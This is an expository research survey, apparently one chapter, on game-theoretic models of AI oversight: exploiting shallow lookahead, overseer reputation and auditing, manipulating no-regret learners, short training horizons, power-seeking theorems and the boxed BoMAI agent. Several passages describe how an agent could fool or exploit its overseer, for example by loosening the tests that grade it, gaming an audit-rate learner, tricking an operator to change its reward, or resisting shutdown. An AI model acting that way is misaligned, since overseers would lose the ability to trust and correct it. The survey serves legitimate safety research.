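An inspection example shows the uses and limits of commitment. An agent can do a job properly, for a payoff of 0, or cut a corner. The overseer then inspects the job with probability q. If the agent cuts a corner, it gets +1 if the overseer doesn't inspect and −3 if the overseer does.

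With a lookahead of 2, the agent sees the result of the inspection and values the shortcut at (1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q. An overseer who commits to inspecting slightly more than a quarter of jobs therefore prevents every shortcut. With a lookahead of 1, the agent stops at the position before the inspection and evaluates that. If its evaluation function gives that position +1 for the time saved, it takes the shortcut whatever q is. The overseer can still catch the shortcut and repair it, but cannot deter it by promising to inspect.

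### How hard it is to find the best exploitation

The same difference explains most of Kroer and Sandholm's results on how much computation the rational player needs. For a narrow class of opponents, they found efficient methods, whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the game. The remaining cases are NP-hard, so an efficient method for any of them would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient method.

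| What the limited player knows of the position | Lookahead | How it chooses between equally good actions | Finding the best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | By a fixed rule, or to the rational player's disadvantage | Polynomial time |
| Everything | 1 | To the rational player's advantage | NP-hard, and no efficient method guarantees more than 7/8 of the best result unless P = NP |
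| Everything | 2 or more | Any way | NP-hard |
| Only part | 1 or more | Any way | NP-hard |

When the limited player knows its position and looks one level ahead, its preferred actions depend only on h, so the rational player's commitments cannot change them. If the limited player breaks ties by a fixed rule, the rational player can predict all of its moves and choose the best response. If ties are broken against the rational player, the only remaining uncertainty is which of the tied actions the limited player will take. The result is a smaller zero-sum game, which standard linear programming can solve.

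The problem is harder when ties go in the rational player's favour. Kroer and Sandholm prove this with a game built from a classic logic puzzle. The puzzle has a set of statements and a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, such as "statement 4 is false", and holds if at least one is met. The aim is to label each statement true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold.

The game starts with a randomly chosen clause, and the limited player picks one of its three conditions. The rational player learns which statement the condition is about, but not which clause it came from, and declares the statement true or false. It earns 1 if the condition is met. The limited player gets the same payoff whatever it does, so it favors the rational player by picking a condition that will be met, if there is one. The rational player's best commitment is therefore the assignment of true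 and false that makes the most clauses hold. The computer scientist Johan Håstad had already proved that no efficient method can guarantee more than 7/8 of that maximum unless P = NP.

For a lookahead of 2, Kroer and Sandholm give the limited player an extra option that pays it 2/3 and the rational player nothing. The limited player now foresees the rational player's answer and picks a condition only if it is likely enough to be met. To earn the full payoff, the rational player must satisfy every clause at once, which is NP-hard under any tie-breaking rule. Hidden information has a similar effect even with a lookahead of 1, because the limited player has to infer its position from the rational player's strategy.

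These results concern the worst case and the best possible exploitation. They offer a shallow player little protection, since an opponent may find a profitable trick without finding the best one. They matter more to an overseer who wants a guarantee that an inspection policy is the best available.

### Experiments in two small poker games

Kroer and Sandholm measured how much a rational player can win from a limited one in two poker games. Kuhn poker has 55 positions and a deck of one king, one queen and one jack. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card, followed by one round of betting with bets of one chip. KJ has 199 positions and a deck of two kings and two jacks, with a shared card turned up between two rounds of betting. Most cases took less than two seconds to solve, but a third poker game with 1,935 positions remained unsolved after two hours.

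The limited player's evaluation function gave the exact value of each position when both sides play an equilibrium, and ties went against the rational player. Even so, in Kuhn poker, a limited player moving second with a lookahead of 1 lost more than it had to. With a lookahead of 2, it obtained the value of the game, the result that perfect play guarantees.

The exact values did not protect the shallower player because they are correct only if both sides keep playing the equilibrium, and the rational player could deviate from it. A lookahead of 2 removes this problem in Kuhn poker because the second player is never more than two actions from the end and so sees the final payoffs. In longer games a lookahead of 2 stops short of the end, and Kroer and Sandholm constructed an example in which exact equilibrium values do not protect a limited player.

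They then added random errors to the evaluations. In Kuhn poker, the rational player's winnings rose steadily with the size of the errors, at both lookahead depths and regardless of which player was limited. In KJ, a lookahead of 1 did significantly worse than a lookahead of 2 when the errors were small, but about as badly when they were large. The errors in that test affected even the final payoffs, so a player looking further ahead still relied on inaccurate numbers. In a second test, errors built up from the end of the game backwards while the final payoffs stayed exact. The gap between the two depths was largest in this test, in KJ when the second player was rational.

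### The overseer or the agent as exploiter

Either player in Kroer and Sandholm's model could be the overseer. If the overseer is the rational player, the model describes how to control a short-sighted agent by fixing a policy in advance. One of their examples is ticket inspection on public transport, where the fare dodgers think only about the present journey. How well such a policy works depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Inspections, for example, deter only fare dodgers who look far enough ahead to consider the penalty.

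If the agent is the rational player in the model, the overseer is the limited player, who judges a plan by how things will look k steps later. The agent can choose the plan whose later steps suit it most from those that look best at that point. For example, it could loosen the tests that will grade its own code if the overseer checks only that the tests still run. But the limited player in the model makes a new decision at each turn, so an overseer who can stop the agent at every step should be harder to exploit than one who approves a whole plan at the start, unless the damage is already irreversible by the time the overseer can see it, as in a chess trap.

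Whichever side sees further has to know the other's evaluation function, or it may be exploited itself. Suppose the overseer in the inspection example checks 26% of jobs, believing that the agent values being caught at −3. If the true figure is −1, a shortcut is worth 0.74 − 0.26 = +0.48, so the agent takes one on every job while the overseer believes it takes none. Kroer and Sandholm, in a follow-up with Gabriele Farina, computed commitments that allow for uncertainty about the evaluation function. The other side's later moves pose a similar difficulty. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) write in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that earlier methods for exploiting a known weak opponent in large games with hidden information assume that the opponent plays rationally beyond the exploiter's search depth, so they adapt to only a small part of its behaviour.

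The agent may meet this condition more easily than the overseer. Carmel and Markovitch (1994) report in *The M\* Algorithm* that a program can learn an opponent's search depth and evaluation function from few examples, provided it knows which features of a position the opponent considers. Training gives an agent many examples of what its overseer rewards. The overseer knows the rewards it set, but the agent may have learned a different goal from them.

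### Helping a weaker partner

A player who can predict another's mistakes can also help prevent them. *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games* lists tutoring and training, alongside speculation, among the uses of opponent models. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied how a strong chess program must change to be a good partner for a weak one.

Their strong program was a small version of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The weak partner was Maia, which imitates human players and does not search. They mostly used a version trained on games by players rated 1100, who are weaker than about 80% of users of the chess site Lichess. Each side paired a strong program with a weak one, and the researchers tried two ways of dividing the work. In "tag team", a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and the two cannot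 consult. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when playing hand and brain he often picks inferior moves because they suit a weaker partner.

Hamade and colleagues built three strong partners to compete with Leela:

- The *tree* agent searches ahead using Maia's own evaluations and move preferences, so it expects everyone to play like Maia.
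- The *expector* uses models of the other players. In tag team it considers all four ways in which the next two coin tosses could fall and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning, as judged by a strong engine.
- The *attuned* agent is a version of Leela with further training on games played by mixed teams.

All three agents beat Leela over at least 1,000 games per pairing when both sides had Maia as a partner. The expector did best in tag team, with 66.5% of the points, and the tree agent did best in hand and brain, with about 60%. But all three were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess. Playing alone against it, the tag-team versions of the expector and the attuned agent scored 14% and 12.5%, and the tree agent scored 0.5%. Being weaker than Leela isn't enough to make a good partner, though, since teams that used Maia in the strong role lost to Leela's team.

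A move-by-move analysis of tag team shows that the expector won by playing slightly worse than Leela so that its partner could play much better than Leela's. The expector's own moves gave away 1.37 percentage points of winning chances on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Maia, which partnered both, gave away only 3.37 points per move with the expector, compared with 4.21 with Leela.

Only part of this gain came from the expector helping its partner. The expector also set traps for the Maia on the other team, which increased that Maia's loss on its next move by 1.38 points. It helped its own partner most when the opposing Leela moved between them, leaving no weak player to trick. Helping contributed even less to the tree agent's success in hand and brain. Its choices of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse, but when it steered the partner away from a move, the other team's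 next move was worse too. The 66.5% score therefore overstates how much a weak partner would benefit in a task without a weak opponent to exploit.

The expector looked only two plies ahead, and its beneficial effect on the weak players extended no further. The tree and attuned agents also influenced the weak players over longer stretches, apparently by steering the game towards positions that suited them.

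Like the exploiters in Kroer and Sandholm's model, these agents depended on an accurate picture of the other player. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with programs imitating 23 individual people, but it predicted their moves using a generic Maia of similar rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won significantly in 18 of the 23 cases. Agents designed for a stronger Maia, rated 1900, also worked well with the 1100 version, but agents designed for the 1100 version did not always work well with the stronger one. The researchers suspect that the agents designed for the weaker version took more risks to set traps, which the stronger version then avoided. They also paired agents designed for Maia with a version of the engine Stockfish that was restricted to a shallow search and adjusted to play at the 1100 Maia's level. The agents lost, although this partner was no weaker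 than the one they were built for.

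## Patience and commitment in repeated dealings

An overseer's promise to inspect a quarter of all jobs deters an agent only if the agent believes it. In a single game, the overseer has little reason to keep the promise, since inspections take time and an agent that believes in them will behave anyway. Over many rounds, the overseer has a reason to keep it, because later agents can check whether it kept its word. How much a player gains from this depends on its patience (how close its discount factor γ is to 1) and hardly at all on how many moves ahead it can search.

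### A chain store and its rivals

The standard example is a chain store that faces a new potential rival each round. If the rival enters the market, the store can either fight, in which case both lose 1, or share the market, in which case the store gets 0 and the rival makes a profit. If the rival stays out, the store earns more than 1, so the store gains overall from a fight if it keeps the next rival away.

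In 1978 Reinhard Selten analyzed a game in which a chain store faces a series of potential rivals, one per round, and either fights or shares the market with each one that enters. He worked backwards from the last round. The store then has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters. Fighting in the round before would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Every rival enters, and the store never fights. This result became known as the chain-store paradox because it is so hard to believe. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, asks what the 101st rival should do if the store has fought the first hundred.

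In 1982 Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts resolved the paradox by adding a small probability that the store is a type that always fights. An ordinary store can then imitate that type, and rivals stay out until a final stretch of rounds whose length doesn't depend on the length of the game. Outside information can weaken this effect. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026), rivals also receive a public signal about the store's type every round, and they are fully deterred in long games only if the cost of fighting is below a certain threshold.

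### The reputation theorem

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a much more general result. One long-run player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays a single round, having seen all previous play, and moves at the same time as the long-run player. The long-run player has one action it would most like to commit to, and its commitment payoff is what it would earn per round if opponents were sure of that action. If opponents assign any positive probability to the player being a type that always takes this action, then in every equilibrium the player's average payoff is at least a bound that approaches the commitment payoff as γ approaches 1.

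The proof asks what happens if an ordinary player simply takes the action every time. Before each round, the opponent expects the action with some probability p. When the player takes it, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the committed type = old belief / p

If p was close to 1, the belief barely moves. If p was below 0.8, the belief grows by more than a quarter. Since a belief cannot exceed 1, this can happen only so many times. Starting from a belief of μ, the number of rounds in which p is below some level q is at most

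k = ln μ / ln q

For μ = 1% and q = 0.8, k is 20. If opponents respond as the player wants whenever they expect the action with probability 0.8 or more, then at most 20 of them respond wrongly. Opponents don't have to conclude that the player is the committed type; they only have to expect it to take the action this time.

In the worst case for the player, all k mistakes come at the start, when discounting gives them the most weight. Let C be the commitment payoff and W the worst payoff the player can get while taking the action. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, states the resulting bound as

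average payoff ≥ γᵏ·C + (1 − γᵏ)·W

| γ | Effective horizon (rounds) | Weight on the commitment payoff when k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.98 |

At γ = 0.5 the bound guarantees almost nothing, though an impatient player may still do well. The opponents' initial belief, μ, matters less than one might expect because it enters the bound through a logarithm. Cutting μ from 1% to one in a million raises k only from 20 to 61 and lowers the weight at γ = 0.99 from 0.82 to 0.54.

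### An overseer who audits consistently

Suppose a series of agents each do one job, and each can see which earlier jobs the overseer audited. If a shortcut gives an agent a payoff of 4 when the overseer doesn't audit and −1 when it does, the agent behaves only if it expects an audit with probability at least 0.8. If the agents initially assign a 1% probability to the overseer always auditing, then k = 20. An overseer who audits every job therefore faces at most 20 shortcuts, and at γ = 0.99 its commitment payoff gets at least 82% of the weight. In the previous section's inspection example, where the payoff from a shortcut is +1 or −3, an expected audit rate of a quarter deters the agent, so k is only 3.

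Auditing every job is expensive, and in a single game a committed overseer could deter the same agent by auditing 26% of jobs. Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem in 1992 to actions that opponents observe imperfectly, which also covers a commitment to audit a random fraction. Agents then have to infer the rate from the record. Wolitzky's lecture mentions a proof by Gossner that limits the opponents' total prediction error. In the inspection example, it implies that if the overseer audits a share r of jobs, the average number of shortcuts is at most

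ln(1/μ) / [r·ln(r/0.25) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/0.75)]

| Share of jobs audited | Limit on shortcuts (μ = 1%) | Weight on the commitment payoff at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 32 | 0.72 |
| 26% | about 17,400 | 0.00 |

Agents may learn the overseer's audit rate much sooner than these limits allow. But a rate of 26% is hard to distinguish from 25%, the rate at which a shortcut breaks even. An overseer who relies only on its record may therefore have to audit well above the rate that would be enough if agents simply believed the overseer.

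An overseer's reputation also depends on what agents can observe. Overseers often penalise only the violations they detect, and outsiders may see the penalties but not the evidence. An overseer who penalises half of all agents for good reason then has the same record as one who penalises half at random, although only the first deters violations. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) shows that a patient overseer secures its commitment payoff if it loses less by penalising after a detected violation than after good behaviour. If the reverse holds and agents initially think the overseer is unlikely to be committed, it does hardly better than it would with no reputation. In one version of the paper's game with 95% accurate detection, the guaranteed payoff is 0.95 in the first case and about 0.34 in the second. The favourable condition seems likely to hold where the penalty is to reject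 the agent's work, since the overseer loses little by rejecting bad work but wastes good work by rejecting it.

Noisy evidence can also prevent a reputation from forming. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) gives an example in which customers see only whether a firm's product turned out well, which happens with probability p when the firm makes an effort. They believe that a committed firm would succeed slightly more often than p. No real firm can reach that rate, so even a long run of good results never persuades them, and a patient firm earns no more than it could if everyone knew it was uncommitted. This holds however small the customers' error is, though a smaller error presumably takes longer to matter. Agents who overestimate how many violations a strict overseer would catch could discount an overseer's honest record in the same way. A firm or overseer can still build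 a reputation if observers consider possible at least one version of commitment that fits what they see.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that an uncommitted player's reputation, even once established, eventually disappears if opponents see actions only through noise. Once opponents are nearly certain that the player is committed, one lapse hardly changes their minds, so the player starts to lapse, and repeated lapses gradually erode the reputation. This does not contradict the theorem's guarantee, which concerns the discounted average from the start, where the distant future has little weight. For an overseer, the risk is that a good record makes audits seem less necessary.

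### Exploiting an opponent that only learns

The opponents discussed so far reason about what the long-run player will do. Many learning programs are simpler and favour whatever has worked best in past rounds. A player who plans ahead can exploit this by influencing the results they learn from.

Researchers judge such programs by regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, a planner can earn close to its commitment payoff per round against any no-regret learner by repeating its commitment strategy. Against some no-regret learners, it can earn much more by changing its play over time.

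The vulnerable learners are those Deng and colleagues call mean-based, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. They include widely used rules such as multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and EXP3. The game below slightly simplifies Deng and colleagues' example. Each cell gives the planner's payoff, then the learner's.

| Planner | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
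|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, +0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, +1 | +2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the planner loses 2. The planner can get at most 0 from a commitment strategy.

Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds. Left builds up a total of 50, Right stays at 0, and Mid falls to −500. The planner then switches to Bottom. After 50 more rounds, Left has lost its lead and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply, but its total stays below zero until the very end. The planner earns 2 per round for about 450 rounds, or roughly 900 in total.

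The learner has no regret in the technical sense, because no single action would have earned more than its total of about 0 over all 1,000 rounds. But it could have earned 450 by playing Mid in the 450 rounds when it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of loss as the amount the learner would have gained by switching from one action to another every time it played the first. Deng and colleagues prove that a planner cannot earn significantly more than its commitment payoff per round against a learner with low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. If a learning rule can incur a swap regret of R, there is a game in which a planner beats its commitment payoff by a total of R/2.

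Efficient low-swap-regret rules can be built from ordinary no-regret rules by a standard method. They are harder to design when the learner privately observes something new each round, such as which kind of job has come in. Mansour and colleagues found that running a separate low-swap-regret rule for each possible observation can still leave the learner open to exploitation. Being hard to manipulate is also not always an advantage. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, mention contract problems in which both sides gain when the learner uses a manipulable rule.

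Two other situations limit the planner's gain. In a constant-sum game, the planner can gain only at the learner's expense, so the learner's low regret directly caps the planner's gain. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that under certain conditions this gain still grows with the square root of T when the learner's feedback is noisy. The planner is also limited when the learner has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret.

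An overseer who only chooses between auditing and not auditing is such a learner. Suppose it loses 1 point for each audit and 5 for each unaudited shortcut. A patient agent does 500 jobs properly, which puts not auditing ahead by 500 points. The agent then takes a shortcut on every job. Each shortcut reduces that lead by 4, so the overseer starts auditing after 125 of them. By then the agent has taken shortcuts on a fifth of its 625 jobs. It could have taken almost as many by openly committing to shortcuts on just under a fifth of jobs, because at that rate the overseer still loses fewer points by not auditing. So patience gains this agent nothing beyond what commitment would, though 125 shortcuts in a row may do more damage than the same number spread out. An overseer with a third option, such as a quick check, no longer has this limit on its losses automatically.

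Finding the best plan against a learner can be very hard. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a sequence of actions within a small fixed loss per round of the best one against a mean-based learner, even when the planner knows the learner's rule exactly. Like Kroer and Sandholm's hardness results, this result concerns worst cases and near-optimal plans. The two-phase plan above took almost no computation, and it works against every mean-based rule.

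### Reacting late on purpose

An overseer can also reduce what an agent gains by manipulating it. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal, such as a tax authority, that commits to a policy each round and gradually learns how an agent responds. A short-sighted agent reveals its preferences by choosing what is best for it now, but a far-sighted agent may accept a worse result now to mislead the principal and gain more later.

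Their remedy is for the principal to ignore each response until D rounds have passed. Nothing the agent does today can then change the principal's policy for D rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the agent could gain after that is worth at most

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9 and D = 50, this is about 0.05. The agent will therefore never give up more than about 0.05 of its present payoff to influence the principal, so it chooses almost as a short-sighted agent would. For the value to stay this small, the delay has to grow quickly with the agent's patience.

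| Agent's γ | Most it could gain from manipulation at D = 50 | Delay needed to bring this down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 51 rounds |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 117 rounds |
| 0.99 | 61 | 757 rounds |
| 0.999 | 951 | 9,899 rounds |

The delay slows learning. The simplest way to add it is to run D copies of a learning program in rotation, which can multiply the principal's total loss from not yet knowing the best policy by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this added loss in several settings by having the principal learn in batches. In pricing, for example, the delay then adds a term on the order of 1/(1 − γ) to the loss instead of multiplying it. The learning program must also tolerate small deviations in the agent's responses, and the principal has to know γ or try increasingly long delays.

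Delay suits changes of policy much better than penalties. If an overseer responds to a shortcut only by tightening its rules 50 rounds later, an agent with γ = 0.9 gives that response about one two-hundredth of its weight. In Haghtalab and colleagues' model, the agent still receives each round's payoff at once, including any penalty under the current policy. An overseer could likewise penalise a detected shortcut immediately but wait before revising how it audits. The danger is that a loophole stays open for D rounds after the overseer has noticed it. (Waiting to see how a job turns out before grading it is a different kind of delay, covered under "Grading before the consequences arrive".)

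### Do the assumptions fit an overseer and a trained model?

The overseer's patience is probably the easiest condition to meet. An automated overseer may review thousands of jobs a day, so 20 mistakes at the start do it little harm, provided none of them is a disaster. The bound limits only the number of mistakes, so it offers little protection when a single mistake could be disastrous. For example, if an ordinary good round is worth 1 and the worst possible round −1,000, the bound for k = 20 and γ = 0.99 guarantees only about −181.

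AI agents resemble the theorem's short-lived opponents if each instance of a model does one task and its goal horizon ends with that task. If the model also cares about later tasks, its instances may act together as one long-lived player, in which case the theorem fails. According to Wolitzky, a long-lived opponent can suspect that the other side will stick to its action only until the opponent gives in, and will then act against it. Past play cannot dispel this suspicion, because the opponent has never given in. A model might similarly suspect that an overseer who has always treated it predictably will stop doing so once the model cooperates fully. The theorem's result still holds in some versions of the game, including one in which each side's view of the other's actions is noisy enough.

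AI agents are weaker on memory, because an instance usually starts with no record of earlier audits unless someone supplies one. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that game theory normally assumes players remember everything they have seen and done, while language-model agents can be set up to forget. Forgetting can remove some reputation effects from bargaining. An overseer could show each instance the audit log, but the instance would have to trust it.

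Training can partly replace memory. A model that has been through many rounds of steady audits may behave as if it expects them, without reasoning about the overseer. That makes it more like Deng and colleagues' learner, against which a steady policy also works. But no-regret guarantees apply to fairly simple rules that choose from a fixed list of actions, and a neural network trained on changing tasks may not meet them. Once training ends and the model's weights are fixed, it can adapt only to what it sees in its context. The overseer keeps learning, and if it relaxes after a long clean record, it behaves much like a mean-based learner. An agent could exploit this over many tasks only if its goals extended beyond one task and its instances could coordinate.

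The defence by delay depends on the agent's discount factor, which an overseer can't infer from the training settings because a model's goal horizon may be much longer than its optimisation horizon. Haghtalab and colleagues justify discounting by the chance that the agent leaves and another replaces it, but this gives a model no reason to discount if it cares about what its successors achieve. The planner in Deng and colleagues' work does not discount at all. For such an agent, γ = 1, so the bound γᴰ/(1 − γ) is infinite, and a delay removes the incentive to manipulate only if it lasts for all the remaining rounds.

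## Training an agent to look only a short way ahead

The people who train an agent decide how many earlier actions get credit for each reward, though an overseer may never learn how patient the finished agent is. If they keep this optimisation horizon short, training gives the agent no reason to give up reward now for a much later gain, such as a better grade from tests it has loosened. The agent may still care about later outcomes, as discussed in "Why short-horizon training may not produce a short-sighted agent".

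### Three ways to shorten the horizon

Designers can lower the discount factor γ, shorten the episode, or impose a hard cut-off that credits each action only with rewards from the M steps beginning with it. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) describes the usual practice as using a fixed γ below 1 for tasks that continue indefinitely and γ = 1 for tasks divided into episodes.

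The table gives the weight each method puts on a reward. A discount factor of 0.8 has an effective horizon of 5 steps, so "five-step horizon" could describe all three columns.

| When the reward arrives | γ = 0.8 | Cut-off with M = 5 | Five-step episode, action taken at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps later | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 steps later | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 steps later | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
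| 10 steps later | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 steps later | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

With discounting, a large enough reward can influence the agent even if it is far away. In the earlier example, loosening the tests reduces the agent's reward by 1 now and increases it five steps later. At γ = 0.8, this is worthwhile if the later gain exceeds about 3.1. With a cut-off at M = 5, no gain is large enough. But the cut-off is sensitive to timing. If the tests run one step sooner, the gain counts in full and any gain above 1 is enough, whereas the discounted learner's threshold only falls to about 2.4.

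A cut-off also moves forward with the agent, so a reward that is out of range now can come into range later, and the agent may then drop what it was doing to pursue it. Discounting by a fixed γ avoids such reversals, because the relative weight of two future rewards stays the same as they approach. The end of an episode is fixed, so in a five-step episode the horizon shrinks from five steps at the first action to one at the last.

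An agent designed to have a short horizon can easily end up with a longer one in practice. Many learning algorithms add up the rewards of M steps and then add an estimate of all later rewards. The estimate passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so a real cut-off has to leave it out. The horizon also depends on the length of each step. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, mention a system that used γ = 0.99, which seems to give a long horizon, but its steps were 5 milliseconds long, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its weight.

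### Fewer reasons to keep options open

The safety argument starts from the observation that money, computing power, freedom of movement and not being switched off help an agent achieve almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different goals will therefore seek the same kinds of power. Gaining power normally requires sacrifices first and brings benefits later, so a learner that considers only the next reward has little reason to seek it.

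Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the thesis into mathematics. They keep an environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask for how many reward functions a given action is the best one. They measure the power of a state s by how well an agent starting there could do on average across reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · average of (V*(s, γ) − R(s))

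V* is the largest discounted reward obtainable from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent at a junction can enter an "off" state, which it can never leave, or a corridor that leads to three rooms, where it can pick one and stay. Each place has a random reward between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Neither number depends on γ. What does depend on γ is the share of reward functions for which the corridor is the better choice:

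share = 0.5·(1 − γ) + 0.75·γ

The share is 50% at γ = 0, because the agent compares only the corridor's reward with the off state's. It rises to about 73% at γ = 0.9 and 75% at γ = 1. With 99 rooms beyond the corridor instead of three, the share is still 50% at γ = 0 but 94% at γ = 0.9.

Turner and colleagues prove two general results of this kind, one of which holds at every γ. If the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, then the first action is optimal at least as often for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you start with any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward in every possible way, the first action is optimal in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second. But few environments contain such exact copies.

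The other result covers many more environments but applies only at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. An optimal agent then tends to avoid ending up in any particular state, including a shutdown state that it cannot leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score. For γ close to 1, Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

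These theorems support the claim that long horizons make resistance to shutdown more common, but they don't identify a γ below which resistance stops. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that optimal agents with a low γ might still gather power that brings reward quickly. The theorems also describe optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but trained agents are rarely optimal, and designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling.

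### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical agent that combines a short horizon with physical isolation. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0. If nobody presses the button, the episode ends at a time limit.

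BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode ends. By then the operator has given all the rewards BoMAI is trying to maximise, so no plan for the outside world can increase them.

Both the short horizon and the room are necessary. An agent with internet access during a one-hour episode could take control of its reward in the first minute and collect the maximum for the other 59.

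The argument has a gap, because BoMAI has to learn from experience what determines its rewards. Its experience fits equally well whether its reward is what the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If BoMAI believed its reward was the stored number, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process after leaving the room, one that would eventually change that number.

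Cohen and colleagues close the gap by making BoMAI give less initial weight to world models that use more memory to predict what happens within an episode. BoMAI considers a huge set of models, each with ℓ cells of memory for these predictions and unlimited memory for working out what happens between episodes. A model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If the current episode's rewards depend on events outside the room in a model, that model has to track the outside world while it predicts those rewards, which should take extra cells. At β = 0.5, ten extra cells divide a model's initial weight by 1,024.

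The theorem calls a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI always plans with a benign model. The proof assumes that

- the set of models includes the true one, and the agent's beliefs about its human mentor's behaviour likewise include the truth;
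- any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one;
- nobody has tampered with the computer.

Given enough experience, BoMAI's preferred model becomes accurate. If β is small enough, that model probably uses no more memory than the true one. Under the second assumption, an accurate model that uses so little memory must be benign.

The mentor is a person who takes over whole episodes so that BoMAI can learn from unfamiliar behaviour. BoMAI hands over an episode when it expects to learn a lot, and the probability of this falls to zero over time. Despite its restrictions, BoMAI earns at least as much reward in the long run as the mentor would.

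The guarantee depends mostly on the memory assumption, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that above-median programs on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. BoMAI also could not be built as described because, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) acknowledge in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Nor does the guarantee specify how many episodes must pass before it takes effect. For the early period there is only an informal argument that BoMAI should learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it.

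An agent with no plans for the outside world can still damage it. If the operator asks for a medical treatment, BoMAI has an incentive to propose one that convinces the operator, and the treatment will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues consider this manageable, because people can discover the fault later and return better prepared. That works for mistakes that people survive and can trace. A short horizon removes a motive for some kinds of harm but doesn't prevent harm that the agent fails to foresee. The programming agent skips a backup because it gets no credit for protecting the data.

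### Shorter plans for inaccurate models

Short horizons can also improve performance. In their work on planning from estimated models, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, or fitting a plan to accidents in the data. At γ = 0, the best plan is to take the largest immediate reward in every state, regardless of how actions lead from one state to another. As γ rises, more plans could be best, depending on those transitions. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, which allows 1,024 plans, the number that could be best grows from 1 to at least 256 as γ approaches 1. With more such plans, the one that looks best on limited data is more likely to look best only because of errors.

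Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The part due to ignoring distant rewards shrinks as γ rises towards the value the designers use to judge the plan. The part due to errors in the model grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)² and falls in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. The bound is therefore usually smallest at an intermediate γ.

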